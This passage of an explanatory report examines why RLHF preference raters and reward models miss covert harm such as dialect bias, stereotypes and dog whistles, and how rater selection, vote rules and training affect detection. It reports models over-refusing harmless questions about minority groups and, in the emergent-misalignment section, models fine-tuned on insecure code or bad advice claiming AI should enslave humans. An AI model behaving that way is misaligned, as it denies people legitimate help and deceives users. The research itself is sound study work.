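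A reward model can make these mistakes about harm even if raters didn't. Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the public preference datasets used to train these models. Raters can't teach a reward model to recognise bad answers in a dialect that rarely appears in the answers they grade.

The 17 models also gave lower scores to translated answers than to the originals. But people who had checked the translation rules found the results only moderately natural, so the reward models may have been penalising awkward writing. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated themselves, nine of the models gave higher scores to the African American English versions, six gave higher scores to the standard versions, and two showed no clear difference. Those texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't usually score. The two tests leave it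 unclear whether reward models penalise the dialect itself.

All the models preferred a standard English answer even when the prompt was in African American English. Mire and colleagues think this pushes speakers towards the mainstream dialect. Some speakers might prefer standard English answers, though. The paper cites a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

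In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found less consistent preferences in ten newer reward models. Each model scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem written in either standard English or African American English. Eight of the ten showed a significant overall preference, but the differences were small and changed direction with the subject. On average, scores were higher with standard English for algorithm problems and with African American English for logic and planning. The models also scored single words typical of a dialect higher than those typical of standard English.

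Yang also tested nine language models that had not been trained on human feedback. All nine predicted problems in African American English less accurately than the same problems in standard English. Yang then calculated how training on each text would change a model. The changes from the two dialect versions of the same problem were less alike (a similarity of 0.35) than the changes from two unrelated problems in standard English (0.57). Deleting 15% of the letters had about the same effect as switching dialect. Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage of training, but the study trained no models, so it could not show what each stage contributes.

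A reward model is usually built from a language model, so it can inherit that model's opinions as well as its weaknesses. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, controlling for the source and amount of preference data. The reward models still differed in their values, in ways that matched the language models they started from, and raters can't explain that difference. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) likewise found that reward models seem to keep stereotypes similar to those in language models.

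Training seems to reduce some stereotypes more than others. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 reward models on pairs of equally fitting sentences, one with a stereotype and one that contradicted it. Twelve models significantly preferred the gender stereotype and twelve the occupational one, and none preferred the reverse. On race, seven models preferred the stereotype and seven preferred the sentence that contradicted it. The seven that rejected the stereotype were also the highest-ranked on a standard benchmark. The study concludes that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not those about gender and occupation.

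Raters who missed covert harm would produce roughly this pattern. Many people are alert to racial stereotypes but may not notice a gender stereotype in a sentence about a caring nurse or a stern boss. But raters may also have noticed the gender stereotypes and thought them harmless, or developers may have collected more examples about race. A ranking of finished reward models can't distinguish between these explanations.

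### What audits of preference data found

The most thorough audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), examines Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Sharma and colleagues analysed comparisons from the helpful half of this dataset. For the harmless half, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, then picked the more harmful of two. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm. The audit found that their provocations ranged from violent crime to "If you were eating alphabet soup, what would you write?"

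Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 replies, a tenth of those that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. They judged 43.7% harmful because the model had answered a dangerous request or expressed a harmful opinion about a minority. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to understand or had written nonsense. The remaining 11.8% were acceptable because the model refused or explained the problem. Only one member of the team labelled each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain.

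These crowdworkers were real preference raters, but much of the harm was open, and they often picked a bad reply because the other was worse, so the 43.7% is not a miss rate. The Bradley-Terry formula can't record that both replies were bad, because it uses only the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, and no particular score means "acceptable". A developer who treats the chosen replies as examples of good behaviour will be wrong about a large share of them, even if every rater noticed all the harm.

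The audit also found that careful ratings can produce covert harm. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the provocative prompts in the harmless half of the data, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpful half. The team trained three older language models on the data. One of them, GPT-2 Large, then refused 61% of unsafe requests, up from almost none, but it also refused 34% of safe ones. It refused 92% of safe questions that mentioned African Americans, compared with 20% of those that mentioned older people.

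Removing every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms lowered the refusal rates for nearly all the groups, which supports the explanation that the model had learned to associate the names of groups with danger. The team counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some may have been the confused apologies that crowdworkers had often preferred. A rater would find nothing hostile to flag in a polite refusal to discuss African Americans, because the unfairness appears only when the refusal is compared with the answers about other groups.

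In other public datasets, harm of any kind has little effect on which answers people prefer. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that votes from websites like Chatbot Arena do almost nothing to encourage less harmful replies. In the data examined by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), people rejected more toxic answers at a higher rate, but chosen and rejected answers overlapped heavily in toxicity. Since toxicity is easier to spot than covert harm, a reward model probably learns even less about covert harm from these datasets.

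### Training on subtly bad advice

If raters miss harmful advice, a model trained on it might learn more than the advice itself. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security holes and did not mention them. About 20% of the time, the model then answered a set of unrelated questions with disturbing claims, such as that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. This suggests that the model had learned something about deceiving the user, as well as a habit of writing insecure code.

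In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues found the same effect with ordinary advice. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions for extreme sports, and the models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. The advice to skip blood pressure tablets would fit in the medical dataset.

Both experiments trained models to imitate the bad answers directly, which is not how a reward model passes on raters' choices. However, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, also produced the effect through reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers. The study found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model's behaviour.

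That last result is reassuring for RLHF, where good examples are plentiful. The training sets that produced the strongest effects contained only bad answers, whereas careless raters would let through some bad answers among thousands of good ones. It would be more worrying if nearly all the raters missed the harm on a whole subject, because the model would then see few good examples on that subject.

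## How are rater pools chosen, and which choices catch more?

Collecting more ratings from the same pool doesn't add knowledge that all its raters lack. To catch more covert harm, a developer can hire different raters or change how many must object before an objection counts.

### OpenAI's screening test

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wanted labellers who could spot harmful outputs and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Candidates flagged sensitive material in a set of prompts and answers, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent and political text. They also ranked answers by quality. The researchers compared the candidates' flags and rankings with their own, and scored the candidates' written replies to delicate prompts out of 7.

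Finally, candidates answered the question "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" OpenAI wanted a team that could identify sensitive speech for many groups, but said it could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, so it asked about ability instead. It looked for roughly 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and a score of 6 for the written replies. It then made the final choice by judgement.

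The test could screen out people who ignored harm that the researchers thought obvious. Passing it is much weaker evidence that a candidate could recognise covert harm. If one test item in ten had been covertly harmful, a candidate who missed all of those and got everything else right would have scored 90%, well above the cutoff. A candidate would also have lost marks for recognising any code that the researchers had missed.

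The question about cultural groups has a different weakness, because people who have never heard of a code don't know that they can't recognise it. OpenAI also told labellers to skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked, but that instruction fails for the same reason.

OpenAI also hired a second set of labellers from the same suppliers without screening them. These labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the screened labellers did, and they agreed with one another slightly more (77% against 73%). Screening therefore made little visible difference to ordinary preferences. But only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model involved sensitive content, so even a large difference in how the two groups handled covert harm might not show up in these averages.

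Of the 19 labellers who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Some may have recognised coded hostile language that an American researcher would miss, but overlooked American examples, and the screening would not have revealed either.

### A small team or a varied crowd

OpenAI kept its labelling team to about 40 people because a small group working full-time was easier to communicate with. Labellers asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers rewrote confusing instructions. This could help with covert harm, because once one labeller has explained a code, the rest of the team can look out for it. But any gap in the team's knowledge affects all the data. To save money, OpenAI also had only one person label most comparisons, so there was usually no second opinion.

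Anthropic made nearly the opposite choice in the same year. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the company did not filter workers for agreement with anyone, and banned only a few for very poor work. It selected people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. Its researchers hoped that varied data and "the 'wisdom of the crowd'" would be as good value for money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Raters used this way supply independent evidence about what is helpful or harmful, whereas OpenAI's labellers were closer to stand-ins for its researchers.

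A crowd chosen this way is more likely to include someone who knows a given code, because the developer hasn't removed people for disagreeing with the researchers. But Anthropic's crowd was less varied than this argument implies, since all its workers were based in the United States and 68% were White. No published experiment appears to have compared how a small screened team and a large unscreened one grade the same covertly harmful answers, so it isn't clear which approach catches more.

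### From crowdworkers to specialists

Developers have since published much less about their raters. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found that nearly all the detail about choosing raters dates from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI has given no further information since InstructGPT. Google wrote in its first Gemini report that it considered diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but it didn't make clear whether those included preference ratings. Alibaba's documents don't describe how it selects raters.

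These documents also don't show how much feedback still comes from people. Chalkidis reports that most of the alignment data for recent Meta and Alibaba models came from other models. People may not be doing less rating than before, though, because the datasets grew from 50,000 to 200,000 comparisons in early projects to millions in some later ones. Anthropic's May 2025 document for Claude 4 still lists choosing preferred outputs among its data workers' tasks, but doesn't give the number of choices they make or explain how training uses them. Cox's account of OpenAI's Project Lily shows that hundreds of contractors were still rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers in 2026.

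The feature in 凤凰网, which draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, explains the newer workforce as a response to a weakness in ordinary ratings. Chatbots trained on those ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. In programming, a computer can check whether the code runs. To get a similar check for other kinds of work, AI companies began paying professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed criteria for what a good answer must contain. Some workers write the rubrics, others grade answers against them, and others write ideal answers or requests that the AI cannot yet handle.

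The companies that recruit raters advertise their workers' qualifications. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors among the recruits. Their expertise is much more useful for spotting misleading advice than for spotting coded hostility. For example, a doctor would probably notice advice to skip blood pressure tablets, but medical training doesn't help them recognise a dog whistle.

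There are exceptions. PYMNTS gives the example of a civil rights attorney, who might well see the problem with Jamal's interview questions. One advertisement described in 凤凰网 was for an expert in the humour of North American teenagers who could explain jokes by reference to slang, trends and social norms. Recognising coded language takes similar knowledge, although the advertisement doesn't mention harm. Specialists also don't always get work in their specialism. One worker Mercor first hired for her writing later graded a chatbot's tone in conversations with people who seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising English.

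Rubrics also require someone to identify possible harms before grading begins. A doctor can write that an answer about blood pressure must not encourage skipping doses, and a grader with no medical training can then check for it. But the writer has to anticipate the problem, and someone writing criteria for a speech about a factory closure is unlikely to think to add that "cosmopolitan" must not be used as code for Jews.

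The new arrangements have also lost some of the stability that OpenAI valued in 2022. Workers often don't know which company they are working for or why, and projects can stop without warning. The journalist Joe Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that companies like Mercor have scrapped thousands of contracts to restart the work at lower rates. Replacing raters brings new knowledge into a pool but removes people who have learned what to look for.

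### Raters from the groups that comments mention

A more direct remedy is to ask the people a text is about. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* with 25,500 comments from news sites. A third mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither. A supplier recruited three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35, one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool that was neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment, producing 382,500 sets of ratings. All the raters had passed a test of general toxicity questions. The researchers had removed ambiguous examples about the two groups from the test to avoid teaching a "correct" answer.

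The table shows how the two groups' odds of applying each label compared with the control pool's, calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Label | African American raters | LGBTQ raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1% higher (not significant) | 4% higher |
| Identity attack | 6% higher | 10% higher |
| Insult | 6% lower | 8% higher |
| Profanity | 5% higher | 4% higher |
| Threat | 40% higher | 22% higher |

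Most of these differences are tiny. If the control pool labeled 10% of comments as identity attacks, 10% higher odds would raise that figure to about 11%. The gap for threats is larger, but the pools' average ratings differed strongly on fewer than 1% of comments.

Disagreements ran in both directions, so the averages understate them. For about 12% of comments, a group's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Two panels of five from the same pool would also differ by that much on some comments, so part of the 12% is probably chance. But 71% of the comments with large disagreements mentioned identities, compared with about 50% of those with none, and chance alone doesn't readily explain that difference.

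One commenter complained about a crime story that "not mentioned in the story is that the killer was black". All five African American raters called the comment toxic, and none of the control raters did. Its literal content is a fact about one man, and the hostility is in the hint that newspapers hide Black crime. The split was reversed for another comment, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family", which four of five control raters called toxic and no LGBTQ rater did. Goyal and colleagues took these examples from the 100 comments with some of the largest disagreements, so the examples show what a targeted pool can add, but not how often it does.

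The researchers then trained a toxicity classifier on each pool's ratings and measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On HateCheck, a standard set of test cases for hate speech, the classifier trained on LGBTQ raters scored 0.792, the control classifier 0.746 and the one trained on African American raters 0.709. The order was reversed on ordinary news comments, where the LGBTQ classifier scored 0.869, the control 0.903 and the African American classifier 0.914. General crowdworkers had labeled the news comments, so a classifier could score lower there for agreeing with LGBTQ raters instead. Even so, a targeted pool didn't produce a better classifier on every test.

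### Matched raters and an arbitrator

These raters judged news comments. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tried matching on conversations with a language model, which is closer to a preference rater's job. In the study, 225 people tried to make a model break a given safety rule, and 286 people took part in judging the resulting 8,360 conversations. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions named a target by race, gender or both, such as Black women. Two annotators from that group normally judged whether the model had broken the rule and explained their answers. For comparison, the team also gave some of these conversations to annotators outside the group.

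| Rule | Matched annotators who said the model broke it | Unmatched annotators | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

Matching made a modest difference for hate speech and no clear difference for stereotypes. The overall difference is less certain because the paper's figures conflict. In its text, matched annotators flagged 45% of conversations and unmatched ones 30%, but in its table the rates are 45% and 39%. Even 39% looks too low, because unmatched annotators flagged 41% in both categories and their combined rate can't be lower than that. The overall gap was probably nearer four points than fifteen.

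Weidinger and colleagues describe the matched annotators as more sensitive, but a lower threshold for flagging could also explain their higher rate. The researchers read a sample of explanations and found that the two groups objected to different things, which offers some support for a real difference in what people noticed. Matched annotators more often objected when the model referred to the group indirectly or offered a "positive" stereotype. Unmatched annotators seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive statement, and more likely to excuse a conversation because the model had added a disclaimer. But the researchers did not count these patterns, and every annotator knew which rule to look for.

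STAR also brought in a third person from the same group when two annotators' answers were at least two steps apart on the four-point scale. This arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations before making a further judgement. Arbitrators usually weighed both arguments and gave their own reasons rather than picking a side. Their reasons showed that some disagreements were about the rules, such as whether a fictional story can promote a stereotype. The study didn't test whether arbitrated labels were more accurate. If both annotators missed a harm, they agreed with each other, so no arbitrator saw the conversation.

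### How many raters must object?

Even when one member of a panel notices a harm, the others can outvote them. Suppose five raters judge each answer, and each independently notices a covert harm 20% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless answer 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of them flags a harmful answer is

1 − (1 − 0.20)⁵ = 67%

while the chance that at least three do, which is what a majority vote requires, is about 6%. For harmless answers, the corresponding figures are 23% and 0.1%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 answers, of which 1% are harmful.

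| Raters who must flag the answer | Harmful answers caught, of 100 | Harmless answers flagged, of 9,900 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 67 | 2,240 | 3% |
| At least two of five | 26 | 224 | 11% |
| At least three of five | 6 | 11 | 34% |

A majority vote of five raters misses nearly all the harm here. Requiring only one flag catches most of it, but 97% of the flags are wrong. All three rules use the same ratings, and a developer chooses between them mainly by deciding how many false alarms to accept. The signal detection criterion c rises from about 0.15 when one flag is required to 2.3 when three are.

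A second review makes the one-flag rule more practical. If a reviewer who knows the relevant codes rereads the 2,307 flagged answers and confirms 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, 54 harmful answers and 112 false alarms remain, so about a third of the remaining flags are correct. The majority vote was about as precise but caught only six harmful answers. If the reviewer came from the original pool and noticed only 20% of the harm, just 13 harmful answers would remain. A second review therefore helps much more when the reviewer has relevant knowledge that the original raters lacked.

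The calculations assume that raters' chances of noticing are independent, which is unlikely when a developer recruits them all from the same place. Suppose 40% of raters notice half of the codes and nobody notices the other half. The average chance of noticing a code is still 20%, but the one-flag rule catches only 46% of the harm, because it catches 92% of the first half and none of the second. Adding raters from this pool would bring the total closer to 50% but never above it.

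If one person in five knows a code, a panel of five has a 33% chance of including nobody who does. A developer who keeps that panel for a whole project will miss the code every time it appears. Small, stable teams run this risk, although rotating people between panels would spread the knowledge around.

These rules also require a separate question about harm, because a rule that rejected an answer whenever any rater voted against it in an ordinary comparison would reject nearly everything.

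### Giving some raters more weight

Counting flags treats every rater as equally likely to be right. A developer who knows each rater's hit rate h and false alarm rate f can combine the flags more accurately. The calculation starts with the odds that an answer is harmful before anyone reads it. Then

- for each rater who flags the answer, multiply the odds by h / f
- for each rater who doesn't, multiply them by (1 − h) / (1 − f).

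Suppose five raters check answers for hostility toward a particular group. One rater belongs to that group and notices 60% of such harm, while the other four each notice 10%. Every rater wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, and 1% of all answers are harmful. A flag from the group member multiplies the odds of harm by 12, while a flag from any other rater doubles them. If only the member flags an answer, it has about a 9% chance of being harmful. If the other four flag it and the member doesn't, the chance is about 6%. A majority vote would therefore keep the first answer and reject the second, even though the first is more likely to be harmful.

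Acting on the member's flag alone would catch 60 of the 100 harmful answers and wrongly flag 495 harmless ones. In the earlier example, the one-flag rule caught 67 but raised more than four times as many false alarms.

The example depends on the group member being six times as likely as the other raters to notice the harm. Neither Goyal and colleagues nor Weidinger and colleagues found a difference nearly that large, though their materials also included plenty of open hostility, which would narrow the gap. Group membership is at best a rough guide to whether a rater knows the codes used against that group, so a developer would do better to weight each rater by measured performance.

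Measuring raters' performance requires test answers already known to be harmful or harmless. Without them, developers may estimate a rater's reliability from how often they agree with the other raters. For covert harm, that could be worse than weighting all raters equally, because the only rater who knows a code would look the least reliable. OpenAI's 75% cutoff carries a milder version of the same risk.

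A developer can also train a reward model to predict each rater's choices separately and decide later how to combine the predictions. This keeps a minority's objections in the data, but it needs many ratings from each person. Ouyang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that developers might give more weight to labellers from a minority group when text disproportionately affects that group. They had little opportunity to try this with their own data, because most comparisons had only one labeller.

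### What targeted pools ask of people

Sending hostile material to raters from the group it targets concentrates unpleasant work on a few people. Suppose a pool of 100 raters includes five transgender people, and 200 answers mention transgender people. If two transgender raters read each answer, each of the five reads 80 answers. If the whole pool shared the work, each rater would read four.

Goyal and colleagues tried to reduce the burden on raters by limiting comments that scored high on Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector, to 30% of the total, and by giving raters a chat room for support. The limit probably worked better for slurs than for implied hostility, which the detector often misses. STAR let raters rest and opt out of tasks.

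Matching also requires somebody to record raters' ethnicity, sexuality or other private traits. In Goyal and colleagues' study, raters knew that their identity had determined their pool. The supplier kept that information and sent the researchers ratings under pseudonyms, which protected raters' privacy from the researchers but not from the supplier. It would be less intrusive to ask candidates what particular phrases mean and hire those who know, whatever their background. This test would also avoid the legal obstacle that OpenAI described, but it can cover only codes that its writer has heard of.

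A single matched rater can be a poor substitute for a group's view. In the chatbot ratings that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed, Asian women agreed less with one another than with everyone else. STAR used two matched annotators per conversation, and Goyal and colleagues used five per pool, all under 36. Even with only two per conversation, STAR's organisers could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they wanted. Matching also can't help with a harm whose target nobody has identified, because the developer doesn't know whom to ask.

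### When too many flags do harm

False alarms can hurt the same groups that a targeted pool is meant to protect. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research in which Perspective API scored harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic more often than tweets by known white supremacists. Drag queens may use insults affectionately and reclaim slurs, and white supremacists can write politely.

More recent automated systems have similar trouble. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters that developers use to clean training text and three "guardrail" models that block unsafe prompts or answers. Among web sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Meta's Llama Guard labeled 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people unsafe, compared with 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the figures were 68.3% and 43.6%.

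Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and said whether they would remove each one, and what harm removing or keeping it might cause. They would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that a guardrail had flagged. Stranisci and colleagues had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and two students can't settle what is harmful, so the true rate of wrong flags may be much lower. The study tested automated systems rather than raters, but a one-flag rule applied to human ratings could produce the same result, because texts about contested identities give every reader more reasons to object.

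In RLHF, too many flags can also teach a model to refuse harmless questions about a group, as in Chehbouni and colleagues' audit. Members of the group can help prevent this as well as catch more harm. Among the comments on which African American raters strongly disagreed with the control pool, they called 4.5% toxic, while the control pool called 7.2% toxic. Under a one-flag rule, one outsider's objection outweighs any number of members who see nothing wrong. If members do the second review instead, they can confirm that the remark about the killer's race is hostile and clear the one from the person who fears for gay relatives.

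## What have training and assistance for raters achieved?

Instead of replacing its raters, a developer can try to improve them by explaining what to look for, correcting their practice answers, giving them a list of codes, or letting a language model help. These efforts often change how much people flag, which is easy to measure. Showing that people have become better at recognising harm also requires testing them on harmless text.

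### Telling annotators about a writer's dialect

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that crowdworkers labelling two widely used collections of tweets tended to mark African American English as offensive or abusive. Classifiers trained on those labels had the same bias. One classified 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English more typical of White users.

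The researchers then tested whether better-informed annotators would do this less. They took 1,351 tweets and had five Mechanical Turk workers judge each one under each of three sets of instructions. A control group got no information about dialect. A second group saw each tweet's likely dialect and a reminder that dialect can be a clue to the writer's race. A third group had to consider the writer's likely race directly. The table shows how workers answered when asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone.

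| Instructions | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |

A short note cut the "yes" answers by about a quarter. Workers also said whether the tweet offended them personally. Thinking about the writer's race reduced the "yes" answers to this question from 26.9% to 18.0%, while information about dialect made no significant difference.

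The notes reduced false alarms if the extra "yes" answers in the control group were mistakes. Most of those answers probably were mistakes, but the sample deliberately included tweets that earlier workers had labeled hateful or abusive, and the published results don't separate these from the harmless ones. Some workers may have excused a real insult because they thought a Black person had written it. Sap and colleagues mention that people who don't want to seem prejudiced may answer differently, and 75% of their workers were White.

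The experiment did not test whether workers missed harm, so it doesn't show whether a note about a phrase's use on far-right forums would help raters recognise hostile uses of that phrase.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) labelled language model outputs, a task closer to a preference rater's. They wrote 1,792 harmless prompts that each touched on a stereotype, such as "Mohammed got into the plane to [BLANK]". They gave each prompt three times to each of four models, one version of Meta's Llama 1 and three of Llama 2, and collected 21,504 answers.

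Much of the harm they found was covert. When a prompt said that Mohammed had just signed up his kids for an activity, the largest Llama 2 model declined to name one, because it might "promote harmful or violent behavior". When the name was John, it suggested an art class. The researchers called this a harmful refusal and found it in 9% of the largest model's answers. An automatic toxicity classifier scored every answer as non-toxic.

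Two members of the team labelled each answer, and another person settled disagreements. The team wrote its guidelines only after labelling some of the data. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the labellers disagreed about roughly 8% of answers before the guidelines and 3% afterwards. The guidelines probably helped, but the labellers had also had more practice by then, and the comparison was not randomized. The labellers had designed the categories themselves.

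Only a minority of the recorded disagreements about this model were about harm. In 45 cases the labellers disagreed about whether a refusal was harmful. In 93 they couldn't agree whether an answer was partial or a failure, and in 66 whether it was partial or complete.

Agreement can also rise while raters miss more. About 3% of the smallest Llama 2 model's answers were harmful refusals. Suppose two raters each spot half of these, independently, and never flag a harmless answer. They will disagree about 1.5% of all answers. If both then follow a new guideline to treat every polite refusal as harmless, they will stop disagreeing but miss all the harmful refusals.

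One answer in the study said that a man named Tanaka had never visited Lebanon because he was "too busy with his job as a ninja". A labeller with an East Asian background marked it as harmful, but a North African labeller didn't. Guidelines can pass on what one labeller noticed by including the answer as an example, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

### Lessons from staff appraisal and misinformation games

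Companies trained people to rate other people long before they trained people to rate chatbots. In frame-of-reference training, a trainer tells managers which aspects of an employee's work to judge and describes good, average and poor performance on each. The managers then rate practice cases, often on video, and the trainer explains how experts rated the same cases and why. This usually brings managers' ratings closer to the experts'. An older approach warned managers about common errors, such as being too lenient. It could make them less lenient but no more accurate, because a manager can lower everyone's ratings without getting better at recognizing who works well.

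A developer could easily copy the frame-of-reference method. Raters would judge practice answers containing coded language, implied stereotypes and bad advice, mixed with similar answers free of these problems, and a trainer would explain each mistake. But appraisal researchers count a rating as accurate when it matches the experts' rating, so trainees would also learn to miss what the experts miss. Also, unlike managers appraising staff, preference raters often don't know what they are assessing.

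Studies of coded language already use parts of this method to prepare their annotators. ElSherief and colleagues trained research assistants, who discussed their disagreements after each practice batch. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), two annotators practised on 150 items before labelling 2,000 social media posts. They agreed very well about which posts contained a coded expression (a kappa of 0.85). Neither study gave the same items to an untrained comparison group, so the agreement can't be credited to practice alone.

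Psychologists have tried to protect people from misinformation with "inoculation", which shows them a weakened example of a manipulative technique and explains how it works. In the browser game Bad News, players run a fake news site and learn to use emotional language, impersonation and conspiracy theories. Afterwards they tend to rate false headlines as less reliable, so the game appears to work.

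Researchers disagree about how such games affect people's judgements of true headlines. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier experiments using methods from signal detection theory, and concluded that players had become more suspicious of news in general but no better at telling true from false. For example, if people reject 70% of false headlines and 30% of true ones before playing, and 80% and 42% afterwards, they catch more falsehoods, but their sensitivity (d′) is about 1.05 both times. Researchers including some of the method's developers later pooled a larger set of experiments and found that inoculation improved discrimination without a general rise in suspicion. The effect may depend on the game or video, and on whether people get feedback on their judgements.

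Training raters on covert harm, including with Google and Jigsaw's instructions for covert toxicity, could also make them object to harmless text. Raters trained only on harmful examples might object to every mention of "cosmopolitan", even in travel guides.

### Why lists of codes go out of date

A rater who doesn't know a dog whistle could look it up, most obviously in the glossary that Mendelsohn and colleagues published in 2023. It explains 340 dog whistles, with over 1,000 variants, and gives a real example of each. The researchers collected them from academic work, journalism, blogs and wikis, and invited the public to send in more. They call their subject "a moving target". They were also outsiders to nearly all the groups that use dog whistles, and people inside those groups have little reason to help, because a dog whistle is much less useful to them once it has been published.

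Their analysis of speeches in the US Congress includes a coded term that stopped working as code. In 1988, the members who mentioned Willie Horton were extremely conservative on average. After critics publicly called the advertisement about him racist, his name soon became associated with more liberal speakers, presumably because they were citing the advertisement as an example of racist campaigning. A rater using an outdated list of coded terms might flag such criticism as a covert racist appeal.

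Meanings can also spread from one community to another. Boholm and colleagues tracked this on Flashback, the Swedish forum with the anti-immigrant current, and the family forum Familjeliv. For each quarter from 2010 to 2024, they measured how closely a word's use on a forum resembled the coded replacements that people had given in the Swedish survey:

intensity = 1 − arccos(s) / π

Here s is the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers produced by a language model. One list represents the sentences that contained the word in that quarter, and the other represents the coded replacements. The intensity of "remigration" rises if people increasingly write it in the same sort of sentence as "deportation".

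The researchers then found that changes on Flashback helped to predict changes on Familjeliv three to nine months later, but not the other way round. A formal test supported this for "enrich" and "remigration" but not for "globalist". The test only assesses prediction, so a news event could have affected both forums, with Flashback reacting sooner.

The evidence is best for "enrich". Familjeliv users wrote "globalist" only 122 times and "remigration" 289 times in the whole period, so the researchers had to estimate values for many quarters. They suggest that members may avoid "globalist" because they already associate it with antisemitic conspiracy theories.

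If other codes spread in the same way, a developer who watched the more radical forums could warn raters some months before a coded meaning became common elsewhere. With a list revised only once a year, the warning might come too late. But Boholm and colleagues followed three words they already knew about, and someone compiling a list also has to find new ones.

### Finding codes that nobody has listed

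Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, tested whether software could find unlisted dog whistles. They gave each system a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles in it, and the system had to find the rest. Their own method looked for posts similar to those containing the dog whistles it was given. It then either prompted a language model to list any dog whistles in those posts, or filtered the posts and picked out important words.

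The table shows the best result on each collection. The F0.5 score runs from 0 to 100 and gives more weight to avoiding wrong suggestions than to finding codes.

| Collection | Suggestions that were known dog whistles | Dog whistles found | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, every post thought to contain a dog whistle | 20.3% | 56.3% | 23.3 |
| Gab, a far-right social network | 14.8% | 1.7% | 5.7 |
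| Twitter, most posts harmless | 10.0% | 1.5% | 4.6 |

On the Twitter data, which is closest to ordinary online text, the best system found almost none of the dog whistles. A different setup found 60% of them, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were right, so a person checking them would have had to read over 100 for each real dog whistle.

The systems struggled to find newer codes such as "jogger", which became a racist code in 2020 after Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man, was killed while out running. They did better on older and more explicit terms such as "illegal aliens". Some of the filters relied on hate speech detectors, which favoured posts with open slurs.

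These scores probably understate what is possible now. Sasse and colleagues used small, open models from 2023 and 2024 so that others could repeat the work, and current models contain far more knowledge. The benchmark also uses Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary as its main reference, so a system would lose points for discovering a new dog whistle.

### Can current models spot what raters miss?

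A language model that already recognizes the codes could be more useful than a list, because it can also take the context into account. Kruk and colleagues tested language models on the same 100 sentences as their crowdworkers. The table compares two of the models with the workers, using rates calculated in the same way.

| | Coded sentences flagged | Harmless sentences flagged | Coded sentences with the right meaning given |
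|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 61% | 28% | 22% |
| GPT-4, without examples | 90% | 20% | about 26% |
| Gemini, with examples | nearly all | about 26% | about 73% |

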